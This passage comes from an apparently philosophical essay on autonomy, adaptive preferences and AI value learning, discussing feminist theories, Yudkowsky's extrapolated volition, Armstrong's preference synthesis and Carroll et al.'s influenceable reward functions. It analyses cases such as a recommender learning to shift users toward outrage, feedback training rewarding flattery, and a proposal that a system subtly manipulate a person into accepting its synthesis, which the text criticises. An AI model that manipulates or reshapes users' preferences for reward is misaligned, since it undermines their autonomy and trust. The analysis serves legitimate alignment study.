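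A drawback of this reply is that it counts the wife as autonomous in deferring, even if Friedman would call her less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms. Anyone who still finds her situation troubling must object on other grounds, which is not hard to do. They can say that her husband treats her unfairly by accepting so much and giving so little, or that a society which teaches only girls to defer is unjust. Neither objection depends on whether her preferences are her own.

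### Meyers on the skills of reflection

Diana Meyers attacks the argument earlier, at premise 3. She also leaves open what an autonomous person may want, but she thinks reflection requires more skill than most procedural accounts suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomous people, on her account, use a repertoire of skills to discover what they are like, define who they want to be and direct their lives accordingly. An upbringing can damage these skills. Meyers thinks Western societies encourage girls to be emotionally perceptive, which probably helps them with self-discovery but makes self-definition and self-direction harder. If so, many people who seem to endorse their own subordination have not reflected well enough for premise 1 to apply to them.

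Hill's description of a wife who tends not to form her own interests fits this diagnosis, because she does little to define herself. Meyers also distinguishes deciding well in a particular situation from deciding the major questions of one's life, such as whether to be a mother. The wife might organise a complicated dinner party without help but never have considered whether to build her life around her husband's wishes.

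Wald adds self-trust to this account. If other people routinely doubt what someone says because of who she is, she may start to doubt her own judgement, and then she will use her skills badly or not at all. This explains how oppression could damage her reflection without anyone telling her what to conclude.

Meyers's account also suggests that exercising women's imagination would help. She discusses education programmes about female genital cutting that did this rather than simply telling women to give up the practice. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Meyers still thinks that some women who have developed the necessary skills will choose to comply, and she would accept their choice.

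Meyers can explain many cases, but she cannot explain the most important one for the argument, in which the deferential wife is imaginative and perceptive, has thought hard about other ways of living, and concludes that serving her husband is her vocation. Meyers must either accept the wife's endorsement, as Christman would, or say that nobody with good skills could reach that conclusion. The second answer would restrict the content of what people can endorse.

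### Adding requirements

Others accept premises 3 and 4 and revise premise 1. They hold substantive accounts of autonomy, which also restrict what an autonomous person may want, believe about herself or be subject to. In her paper on the feminist intuition, Stoljar argues for restricting the content of autonomous preferences. She holds that the deferential wife is not autonomous because the norms behind her preferences oppress her, and that no amount of reflection would change this.

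On this kind of view, giving her more information would not help either. The philosopher Susan Babbitt argues that even if the wife reasoned perfectly and could vividly imagine the consequences of every option, she would still choose deference, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. She would need something more like a conversion to choose otherwise. If Babbitt is right, the assistant would do the same thing whether it followed the wife's informed preferences, in Gabriel's sense, or the preferences she already has.

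Garnett presents a dilemma for the claim that the deferential wife lacks autonomy. If autonomy is government by the self, she may have it, because human psychology is so flexible that almost any attitude, including deference, could belong to someone's deepest self. If certain attitudes instead undermine autonomy whether or not they belong to the self, it is unclear why holding them is a failure to govern oneself rather than a mistake about what is valuable. Plenty of people have mistaken values, and we don't usually think that this alone makes them less autonomous.

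The second half of the dilemma is less of a problem for designers than for philosophers. A designer could decide that the system will not act on endorsements of subordination, without claiming that the wife lacks autonomy. But the designer would then need to define subordination and defend that definition to users who disagree, and would no longer be using the two tests to decide the matter.

Benson has a weaker requirement, that a person must have a sense that she is worthy to act and able to answer for what she does. In his 1994 example, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passionate, excitable woman has occasional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, regards this as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him, and the scientific establishment agrees with him, so she comes to believe that she is incompetent. Her ability to reason is intact, and her husband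 need not have lied to her. But Benson thinks she is no longer autonomous, because she has lost that sense of herself.

Whether the wife in Hill's example meets this requirement depends on what self-worth is. She thinks that her interests matter less than her husband's, which suggests that she has too little self-worth. But Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, notes that she is proud of her role and of how well she performs it. The student in Benson's own example raises the same problem, since she may be confident that she can justify her beauty treatments by the standards she accepts. A system that looked for low self-esteem might therefore identify the physician's wife but miss Hill's wife and the student.

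### Oshana on social relations

Marina Oshana thinks all these accounts focus too much on what goes on in people's minds. For her, autonomy is having actual power and authority over the important matters in one's life. The deferential wife lacks it because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Oshana's opposite case, a newly released prisoner who would rather return to prison. Whatever he wishes, he is autonomous as long as he is out and otherwise competent.

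Khader describes another of Oshana's examples, in which two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but only one of them lives in a society where she could leave. On accounts like Oshana's, the woman who could leave is more autonomous. An assistant could look for this difference without guessing at anyone's motives, since it might know, for example, whether a wife has money in her own name or needs her husband's permission to travel. But it could not tell from these facts which preference to learn, because both women want the same thing and would give the same answer if asked.

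Khader's main objection is practical. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not overriding people's decisions. If autonomy partly consists of good social conditions, then oppressed people have less of it simply because they are oppressed, and the people who dominate them have more. Others would therefore have less reason to respect the wife's decisions than her husband's. Defenders of such accounts can say that some other value, such as freedom from interference, gives others a reason not to coerce her. Khader replies that this freedom is usually thought valuable because it lets people live autonomously. These theorists therefore still need to explain why others should not coerce her.

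Garnett tries to keep what is right in both Oshana's view and the procedural one. He thinks that deference is a relation in which one person rules another. A woman may choose such a relationship with full autonomy, but she is choosing a less autonomous life. This explains why people have conflicting reactions to Hill's wife, since she governed herself when she decided to defer but no longer does so when her husband picks the guests. A system could respect her decision and still recognise that her later requests mostly express what her husband wants.

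### Westlund on answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund also revises premise 1, but without restricting what people may want. She requires an autonomous person to hold herself answerable for the commitments that guide her actions. Being able to give reasons is not enough. As Westlund explains, a deeply deferential person may be able to consider objections and construct arguments, but she doesn't feel that anyone could expect her to do so on her own behalf, because she hears every challenge as if the speaker were addressing someone else through her.

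A friend might ask the deferential wife why her own friendships should count for so little. If she can only refer the friend to her husband, her deference is deep and she is not autonomous. If she feels she owes her friend an answer and explains that she believes a family needs one head, she may be autonomous, even if her explanation is poor. Hill's description could fit either woman. Westlund thinks the second woman's commitment is at least open to her own review, whatever obscure social process produced it.

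Westlund's answerability requirement handles Hill's deferential wife better than the other additions do, because it distinguishes two women whom Hill's description treats as one. It also disqualifies some people who are very sure of themselves, because Westlund thinks being answerable requires the humility to accept that one might be wrong.

But it doesn't fully answer the argument. Someone can be sincerely ready to answer for her values but live where nobody questions them. Westlund accepts that such a person is autonomous, and points out that most people hold some values that nobody has challenged. A critic who accepts premise 4 will say that power over standards works this way, by making the questions unlikely to arise. The student could also discuss her beauty treatments willingly and at length, and end up convinced that everyone else had underestimated how much looks matter.

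An AI system could apply Westlund's idea by asking people for their reasons, but it would have to interpret silence carefully. Westlund is concerned with legitimate requests for justification, and people probably don't owe a justification to a household assistant. If a wife tells the assistant that her reasons are none of its business, that reply may itself be a way of answering for herself.

### Obeying, discounting, asking and widening options

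The assistant has to act while philosophers still disagree. If it suspects that the wife endorses the move only because of standards that keep her subordinate, it could obey her, discount her endorsement, ask her about it or widen her options.

Obeying means helping with the move as she requests. This is the right response if her endorsement entitles her to decide, and it avoids telling her that she doesn't know her own mind. But it can make it easier for her husband to keep getting everything he wants. Obedience can also be subtly paternalistic. If the assistant concludes from her past requests that she has no interest in jobs or friends of her own, it might stop mentioning them, thereby deciding for her what she didn't need to hear.

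If the assistant discounted her endorsement by halving her 3 points, staying would beat moving by 5 to 4.5, and she would lose the decision without finding out why. The assistant would probably be suspicious because she is a wife who defers, so it would be trusting her less because of the group she belongs to. The norms that taught her to serve her husband also taught him to expect it, so a consistent system would have to discount his endorsement too. A fairer reason not to count her points in full is that they copy his. A rule against counting copied preferences would apply equally to a husband who deferred to his wife, and would not require the assistant to decide who is oppressed.

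Discounting can also hurt people whose preferences make sense in an unjust situation. Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and takes care to seem agreeable. Colleagues then find her more competent and less aggressive, and she may get better cases and promotions. Complying doesn't change the expectation and may reinforce it. But if an assistant stopped booking her hair appointments because it suspected internalised oppression, it would hurt Lydia without changing her firm. Khader adds that similar restrictions could hurt disabled women, some of whom use beauty practices to resist a culture that treats them as sexless.

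Khader's arguments favour asking the wife what she wants, because people who seem mistaken about their own interests have often correctly judged how a change would affect them, and people in other social positions find such effects hard to see. The assistant could ask her what she would miss if the family moved, and whether she would want to go if her husband didn't mind either way. But such questions can be condescending, especially if the assistant asks only wives. They also imply that she ought to have wishes separate from her husband's, a standard she may reject. The assistant could reduce both problems by asking everyone in the household the same questions. It should ask each person privately, since the wife might answer differently if she expected her husband to read her answers.

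The assistant could widen her options by finding work she could do in the new city, or by suggesting that the family rent there for six months before selling the house. She can ignore these suggestions, so the risk of paternalism is small as long as the assistant doesn't keep repeating them. They may make no difference to Garnett's version of the wife, who would defer even with excellent alternatives. They are more useful to the many women who are making the best of bad options.

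The risk grows when new options for some people require taking options away from others. The philosopher Clare Chambers proposes a ban on breast implants because she thinks women can escape the expectation of having large breasts only if nobody can buy implants. Khader suspects that women lose something important under such measures. She cites Narayan's point that some veiled women depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity. Closing the shrine might weaken an oppressive custom but leave these women poor. An assistant that only makes suggestions can't cause this kind of harm, but the operator of a large platform could if it removed products or advertisements it judged oppressive.

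Under all four responses, the designer decides which endorsements the system treats as suspect. Premise 2 applies to her as much as to the wife. If the designer grew up among ambitious professionals, she may be suspicious of a woman who gives up her job for her husband's career, yet think it normal to give up every weekend for an employer. The system could then spread her standards to millions of households without open dispute, since users would notice only the suggestions they got. This would be a case of Lukes's third dimension of power, which she had meant to protect people from. She could publish the signs the system uses to identify suspect endorsements and show users when it has acted on them. She could also let users challenge its judgement and switch the feature off, though the deferential wife might well leave that decision to her husband.

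## Idealised reflection as an alignment target

People often reflect when they are tired or misinformed, or when everyone they know already agrees with them. A designer who distrusts Mara's or the deferential wife's endorsement for such reasons could aim instead at what each woman would endorse in better conditions. An idealised preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection. Gabriel's informed preferences are a modest example. In more ambitious proposals, the AI system also works out how the person's character and values would change.

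### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a first goal for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

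To find someone's volition, the system needs a procedure for predicting what they would want if they changed in certain ways. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in a series of clauses. He meant the clauses to apply to humankind as a whole, but we can see what most of them do by applying them to Mara.

| Clause | What the system works out | Relation to the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | What Mara would want if she knew, for example, how the app picks its videos | Neither, though she might reject a desire once she knew its history |
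| Thought faster | What she would want after much more thought | Neither |
| Were more the people we wished we were | What she would want if she had become the reader she wishes she were | Second-order endorsement |
| Had grown up farther together | What she would want after years of living and arguing with other people | Lets in the influences that procedural independence is meant to check |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Which of her desires she wants the system to take into account | Second-order endorsement |

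The system then acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree enough. A final clause lets the system rewrite the whole procedure if people would want that.

Yudkowsky explains the clause about the people we wish we were with a story about Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to because Steve hurts people, but the system looks into his mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his own and will hope so more strongly over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

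This goes further than Frankfurt's theory, which concerns the desires that Fred wants to act on now. Yudkowsky's system predicts what Fred would want after changing in the way he hopes to. If Mara became a devoted reader, she might want to give up comedy, which would dismay her today. The system extrapolates in the direction she endorses now, but she may not endorse the result.

The clause about extrapolating as people wish is closer to Frankfurt's view. The system first checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition. Mara could use this check to exclude her desire to scroll without becoming a different person.

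None of the clauses requires procedural independence. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, now wishes to be even more devoted to her work, so the system would extrapolate her in that direction, even if it also told her what the dean did. Yudkowsky wants social influence in the procedure because he thinks it helps make people kinder. He accepts that the system might exclude some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trashy television show. But it would exclude them because people's extrapolated wishes rejected them, and those wishes would depend partly on which influences the system let in.

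Yudkowsky worries about extrapolating too far. He calls a volition distant if it would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same paper, he removes the rules behind this caution from the core of the proposal because they might make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace.

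Yudkowsky also thinks that people should not extrapolate their friends' wishes beyond the point where the friends would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should defer to him. Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligence from this rule, but a recommender that relies mainly on Mara's clicks is much more like an interfering friend than a superintelligence. It might reasonably predict that she would turn off autoplay if she knew how much longer it kept her watching, but it should not try to predict who she would be after fifty years of personal growth.

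### Armstrong's synthesis

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a research agenda that stays closer to people as they are. He aims to construct a utility function that adequately represents one person's preferences around a single point in time.

He begins with partial preferences, which he locates in people's mental models. He argues that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, even if we assume that the simplest explanation is the right one. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as when Mara thinks "I'd rather be rested tomorrow than tired". To interpret this preference, the system has to work out what "rested" refers to in the world and estimate how strongly Mara holds it.

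At any moment, Mara is thinking about very few such comparisons, so the system must also consider what she would think if asked. Because questions can create preferences, Armstrong allows only what he calls one-step hypotheticals, which are brief questions that don't put a person in an unusual state of mind. "Would you rather finish the novel or see ten more videos?" would qualify, but an hour-long argument about the value of literature would not. He gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where people's ordinary concepts may no longer apply.

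The system next sorts the preferences it has collected into those about the world, those about the kind of person one is, and meta-preferences. Armstrong uses "meta-preferences" to mean preferences about one's other preferences or about how the system should combine them. Other alignment researchers also use the term for limits on how an AI system may influence people. The system groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, and puts their strengths on a common scale.

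It then combines them, starting with the highest level of meta-preference and working down. In a simplified form, the result for an outcome $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_i m_i\, w_i\, U_i(x)$$

where $U_i$ scores outcomes by one of the person's preferences, $w_i$ is the strength of that preference, and $m_i$ is an adjustment that depends on her meta-preferences. Suppose again that Mara's desire to scroll has a strength of 5 and her desire to read has a strength of 3. If her wish not to want to scroll halves the weight of scrolling, reading wins by 3 to 2.5. If the wish is weaker and removes only a fifth of that weight, scrolling wins by 4 to 3.

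So Armstrong treats a second-order desire as different in kind from an ordinary desire, but not as decisive. A vague wish to live by some formal standard, for example, need not override a strong love for a particular person. This is promising for Huck Finn, whose attachment to Jim might outweigh his belief that he ought to turn Jim in. But the result depends on how strongly Huck holds that belief and how the system converts that strength into an adjustment. Armstrong admits that his method involves some arbitrary choices, though he hopes that most reasonable versions would avoid disaster.

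Armstrong has several safeguards against a result that the person would reject. Since the synthesis includes all her preferences, a strong preference against killing everyone counts against any combination of the others that would lead to that. The designers could test the method in complicated artificial environments and check the result against standards that are hard to express as ordinary preferences, such as a general fear of ending up in a world that only looks good. Armstrong also mentions a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve it or stop the system, but can't change anything. Yudkowsky considers this idea too.

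The safeguards don't solve a problem that Armstrong raises. If a machine told someone what she really preferred, she would almost certainly reject the answer, if only because it came from a machine. He suggests that the system could involve her in constructing the synthesis, which seems sensible. He also suggests that if the designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the system to subtly manipulate her into accepting it. When a reader questioned this, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, so they would reject the machine's version in favour of a slightly different one of their own. That may be true, but an endorsement obtained by manipulation would fail the test of procedural independence. It would also be useless as a check, because she would have approved of whatever the system had constructed.

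*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, objects that people are unreliable about the principles by which a system should combine their preferences, and often say things about them that would be disastrous if carried out. Each extra step of reasoning about such principles would therefore make an untrusted system less trustworthy. For instance, Mara might say that logic should always prevail over feeling, with no idea how this would affect her friendships. Armstrong has said that he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences are terrible. But somebody then has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person's own endorsement can't settle that.

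The critique's broader complaint is that Armstrong specifies too many of the system's parts by hand. Image-recognition researchers spent years designing features for programs to look for, but larger models with more computing power and hardly any hand-designed features did better. *Some Comments* proposes first finding out how a system could learn to describe people at the level at which they have values. Someone who wants to be healthy isn't thinking about the state of each organ. If technology allowed it, she might be content to replace some of her organs with machines, but a system that had learned her preference as a description of her organs would try to prevent this. More computing power might help a system learn concepts like health, but it would not determine how much Mara's wish not to scroll should count against her scrolling.

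### When the order of arguments matters

Suppose there are two good arguments about how Mara should spend her evenings. One is that people who stop reading gradually lose the ability to concentrate, and the other is that anyone who works all day is entitled to evenings with no purpose. If she hears the argument for reading first, she starts to take her concentration seriously, and the argument for leisure then sounds like an excuse. If she hears them in the opposite order, she relaxes about self-improvement, and the argument for reading sounds like nagging.

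To put invented numbers on this, let her commitment to reading be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument for reading ($R$) moves her halfway to 1 unless she is already below 0.5, in which case it has no effect. The argument for leisure ($L$) moves her halfway to 0 unless she is already above 0.5. Then

$$0.5 \xrightarrow{\;R\;} 0.75 \xrightarrow{\;L\;} 0.75 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \xrightarrow{\;L\;} 0.25 \xrightarrow{\;R\;} 0.25$$

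Both versions of Mara know the same facts and have heard the same arguments, and each is satisfied with her conclusion and would defend it, so the endorsement test doesn't distinguish between them. A system that averaged them would get 0.5 again and learn nothing from her reflection. An adviser who chose the order would in effect choose which version of her counted as ideal, even if he never said anything false. Whether real people's reflection depends this much on order is an empirical question, but most people can think of a book or a friend that influenced them because of when they encountered it.

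Yudkowsky anticipates some of this. He uses "spread" to mean unpredictability in a person's extrapolated volition, and he wants the system to leave options open when humankind's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made. For Mara, this would mean letting her decide what to do with her evenings. If the spread is too great, he wants the system to ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. These instructions are sensible, but they work only if the system detects the spread. If it simulated Mara's reflection only once, with the arguments in one order, it would get a clear answer and no sign that a different order might change it.

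Armstrong's method is less exposed to the problem, because it describes Mara now and doesn't simulate years of argument. He would count the views of a better-informed, wiser Mara only to the extent that she now wants her preferences to match them. He also limits preferences of the form "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to want it", since the system could otherwise bring long chains of persuasion back in. However, Mara then loses the benefit of arguments that take more than a moment to follow. Asking the brief questions in a different order might also produce different partial preferences.

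### Carlsmith on choosing an idealised self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the theory that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He has been drawn to this theory, but his main difficulty with it is that there are many ways to idealise someone, and he finds no satisfactory way to choose which one counts.

One option is to select a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Giving her full information seems the obvious choice, although Carlsmith points out that facts don't settle conflicts between things people value for their own sake. A fully informed being would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of intricate machinery that computes something the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. The ordinary Carlsmith is tempted to choose a world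 of happy puppies instead, but the other version tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. It is not clear that there is any fact about which of them is right.

Another option is to let a person's present attitudes determine how to idealise her, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith objects that people are as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else. This option also gives people's views about reflection an authority over their other values that nobody has justified. It treats those views as infallible too, although someone could reasonably change her mind about a method of reflection after learning that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

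The remaining option is to let her idealised attitudes determine the procedure, but this is circular, since we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. Even a bad procedure could also easily win the approval of the attitudes it produces. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, they could make him approve of the brainwashing too. There is also no natural place to stop checking. If ten copies of him thought about a question for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think about it for longer. This regress of better and better reflection resembles the regress of higher-order desires that troubled Frankfurt's critics.

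Carlsmith's examples also show that idealisation can't replace procedural independence. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would convert him too. The altruist's idealised self will think he has seen the truth if he reads the novel and becomes an egoist, but will think he has avoided being brainwashed if he doesn't read it and remains an altruist. A designer deciding whether idealised reflection includes the novel has to know whether it persuades people or manipulates them. She may have turned to idealisation because she couldn't answer that question about people's actual histories.

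Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. What he would come to value under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. He does think some choices can be ruled out, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. If nearly every idealised version of Mara regretted the two hours of scrolling, the recommender would have some reason to offer her a way to stop, even if those versions disagreed about whether she should read or ring her sister instead.

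The main reply to Carlsmith is that a designer has to choose some procedure. Serving what Mara endorses today is also a procedure, one with no reflection in it, and it needs a defence too. Yudkowsky says that one can't "bootstrap from a vacuum", because the system must already have some way of finding out what people want before it can even ask them how they want it to extrapolate their wishes. The designer therefore needs a starting procedure good enough for people's extrapolated wishes to improve it. Yudkowsky grants that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standards, but this doesn't trouble him as long as the future is a nice place to live. However, people who ended up with different values would also disagree about which places are nice.

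A more cautious version is to improve the conditions for reflection gradually, with the person approving each step in advance. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to defer to a self one would reach this way. Mara might begin by asking the app to hide its notifications for a week and then decide, with a clearer head, what to change next. This way she avoids handing her life over to a version of herself she can't understand. But the endpoint still isn't unique, since in the example of the two arguments she could approve of every step in either order. The reply shows that designers must start somewhere, which Carlsmith can accept, but not that people have to accept whatever the procedure produces.

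### Whether idealisation removes the marks of social power

If power can shape the standards people reflect with, as some feminist critics argue, better reflection would undo some of the damage. With more knowledge, the physician's wife in Benson's example would see that her husband and the scientists of her day were wrong about her outbursts, and she might well recover her confidence. Armstrong's synthesis also removes preferences that depend on false beliefs about the facts.

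Hill's deferential wife need not be wrong about any facts, however. If she thinks a good wife puts her husband first, she may also think she falls short, and wish she were less irritable when he invites guests without asking. A system that extrapolated her towards the person she wishes she were would make her more deferential than she is now. The gay teenager who believes his desires are evil would fare no better, since he would ask the system to leave those desires out. Similarly, Yudkowsky's procedure removes Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred disowns the hatred behind it. It treats the two cases differently only if the teenager would change his mind about his desires as he learned and thought more.

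He might change it by talking to other people. Under the clause about growing up together, the system predicts how people would affect one another, and contact with happy gay adults could do more for the teenager than solitary reflection. Yudkowsky hopes for this sort of moral growth, and wants the procedure to reach the point where people recoil from practices that now seem normal to them, as slavery once did. But the result depends on whom the teenager meets in the simulation and how much influence they have. If the system reproduced the social relations of his home town, he would spend the extra years listening to the people who had taught him to hate himself.

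Yudkowsky's original rules for combining people's wishes could make this worse. They give a wish more weight for strong feelings and a settled philosophy, and less for inconsistency, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. People who benefit from a hierarchy often have a settled philosophy about why it is right, while those at the bottom may feel only a vague resentment, which would count for less because it conflicts with their beliefs.

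He also concedes that a majority of extrapolated people might be selfish and vote to exclude everyone else. He declines to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the procedure, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own morality on humankind. A designer who is worried about power has reason to take this seriously, since outside influences shaped her own standards too. But leaving the rights out is also a choice, and it puts the minority at risk.

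Armstrong does not promise that his synthesis will improve anyone. If a person is bigoted or selfish, he says, the utility function will be too. He leaves open how to combine different people's functions, but has suggested removing preferences for other people to do badly before adding the functions together. This might protect the teenager from his neighbours' hostility, but not from his hostility towards himself, which the system would find among his strongest meta-preferences.

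The safeguards can also preserve the standards that idealisation was meant to correct. Yudkowsky doubts whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a Last Judge from that time might have stopped a system about to allow it. Similarly, if a system predicted that Hill's wife would stop deferring after enough reflection, and showed her the prediction, she might be appalled and tell it to stop. By Yudkowsky's rule for friends, the system would then have to stop. If it went ahead anyway, it would be overruling her based on a prediction that nobody could check.

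## When the AI system is itself the outside influence

A recommender that could predict how Mara's wishes will develop could often change how they develop. It chooses what she watches every night, and over a year it may do more than her friends to shape what she enjoys and what she thinks is worth enjoying. The bookseller and the hypnotist also influenced Mara, but neither was trying to learn what she wanted. A value learner can score well either by giving her what she wants or by changing her so that she wants whatever is easy to supply.

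### Preferences as part of the state

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model known as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process as

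$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can reach. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function becomes

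$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so a single action can affect both the world and how she judges it. In practice, $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available method of learning rewards would produce if a designer applied it to her while she was in state $\theta$. It will therefore include some of her biases and passing moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers will ever have access to one true reward function behind the changing ones, if it exists at all.

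Suppose that Mara's app can fill half an hour each evening with a quiet feed about gardens and novels or an outrage feed about people behaving badly. At present she rates an evening of the quiet feed 6 and an evening of the outrage feed 2. A single evening of outrage is enough to change her. From then on she rates the quiet feed 1 and the outrage feed 10, and nothing the app does will change her back. (The ratings are invented.)

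A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement in effect scores each evening by what Mara thinks of it at the time. Over $H$ evenings, the two feeds score

$$\text{quiet} = 6H \qquad\qquad \text{outrage} = 2 + 10(H-1) = 10H - 8$$

so outrage wins whenever $H$ is greater than 2. Over a week, it wins by 62 to 42. Nobody programmed the app to make Mara angry, but its actions affect her ratings, and she gives higher ones after the change. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for predictable settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average reward after the change would be higher than the best she could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

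Mara now values a week of outrage at 14 and a quiet week at 42, so she would reject the change. After the change, she would value the week of outrage at 70 and the quiet week at 7. She might also approve of her new taste because she thinks she used to be naive about people, and it would then pass the endorsement test. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

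A designer could try to avoid the ambiguity by writing a single reward function that takes Mara's cognitive state as an input, but would still have to decide whose evaluation of each evening to use. The obvious choice, Mara's evaluation at the time, favours outrage. It also assumes that a 10 from the later Mara is worth more than a 6 from the earlier one. If angry people simply give more extreme scores, comparing 62 with 42 means very little.

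### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could pursue when preferences change. The table groups them by whose viewpoint counts and applies them to Mara's week, assuming she would see the quiet feed if the system did nothing.

| Whose viewpoint | Objective | How the system scores what it does | Mara's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at the time | Real-time reward | By her ratings each evening, added up over the week | Outrage |
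| Mara at the time | Myopic reward | By her ratings that evening, ignoring later ones | Quiet, but outrage if she has already changed |
| One chosen Mara | Initial reward | By her ratings at the start | Quiet |
| One chosen Mara | Final reward | By her ratings at the end | Outrage |
| One chosen Mara | Privileged reward | By the ratings the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Mara without the system | Natural shifts reward | By the ratings she would have had without the system | Quiet |
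| Mara without the system | Constrained real-time reward | By her ratings at the time, but without altering how her preferences develop | Quiet |
| Every possible Mara | ParetoUD | By all the ratings she could come to have | Quiet |

A good reason to use final reward is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it also leaves the system completely free to manipulate them. Even if the app controlled only one evening, it would show outrage, because the outrage would change Mara so that she rated the evening 10, while she would rate a quiet evening only 6. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them and may prefer an answer because they found it flattering.

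Initial reward is less safe than the table suggests. If Mara had loved outrage from the start, the app would keep serving it even if something outside the app made her tire of it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

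Initial reward doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial ratings will push him into writing poetry. He hates being a poet, but the system keeps pushing because his earlier self would have approved.

With myopic reward, a system is optimized only for the immediate rating, so Mara's app would have no incentive to sacrifice tonight's rating for higher ones later. But a myopic recommender also doesn't account for later harm, so it will choose clickbait, which gets a good rating now and leaves the user disillusioned with the app. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon makes the outrage feed problem worse, however, so no single horizon is safe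 for both.

They classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward because it evaluates everything from the viewpoint of what people would want under better conditions. Such an objective is fine if the designer has chosen the right viewpoint, but the problems Carlsmith raises with idealised selves are a reason to doubt that she can choose it.

Natural shifts reward accounts for people changing anyway, but it does not help them change for the better, and it would still push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward prevents any influence by permitting only policies under which the person's preferences develop as they would have without the system. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy they find that meets this standard is to do nothing.

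Their own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to allow influence when it is clearly good. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the standards of $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. In other words, every version of the person must be at least as satisfied with the policy as with inaction. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other qualifying policy could improve on for some version of her without making another version less satisfied. Both Maras might welcome a feed without advertisements, so the app could remove those. But it could never show her the outrage feed, since one evening of it would lower the week's total by her present ratings.

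Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence in some cases or make the system so cautious that it would often do nothing. Their examples are simple and show only that these failures can happen, not how often they do. They also admit that they are making moral judgements about which outcomes are undesirable, and that a reader may dispute them.

### A music course with the same ratings

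Now suppose Mara rates an evening of background playlists 6 and an evening of string quartets 2. The app offers a very good course on how to listen to chamber music. After one lesson she hears things she had never noticed, and from then on she rates playlists 1 and quartets 10. Before the lesson she would rather have kept the playlists, but afterwards she is delighted with the change. Few people would call the course manipulative.

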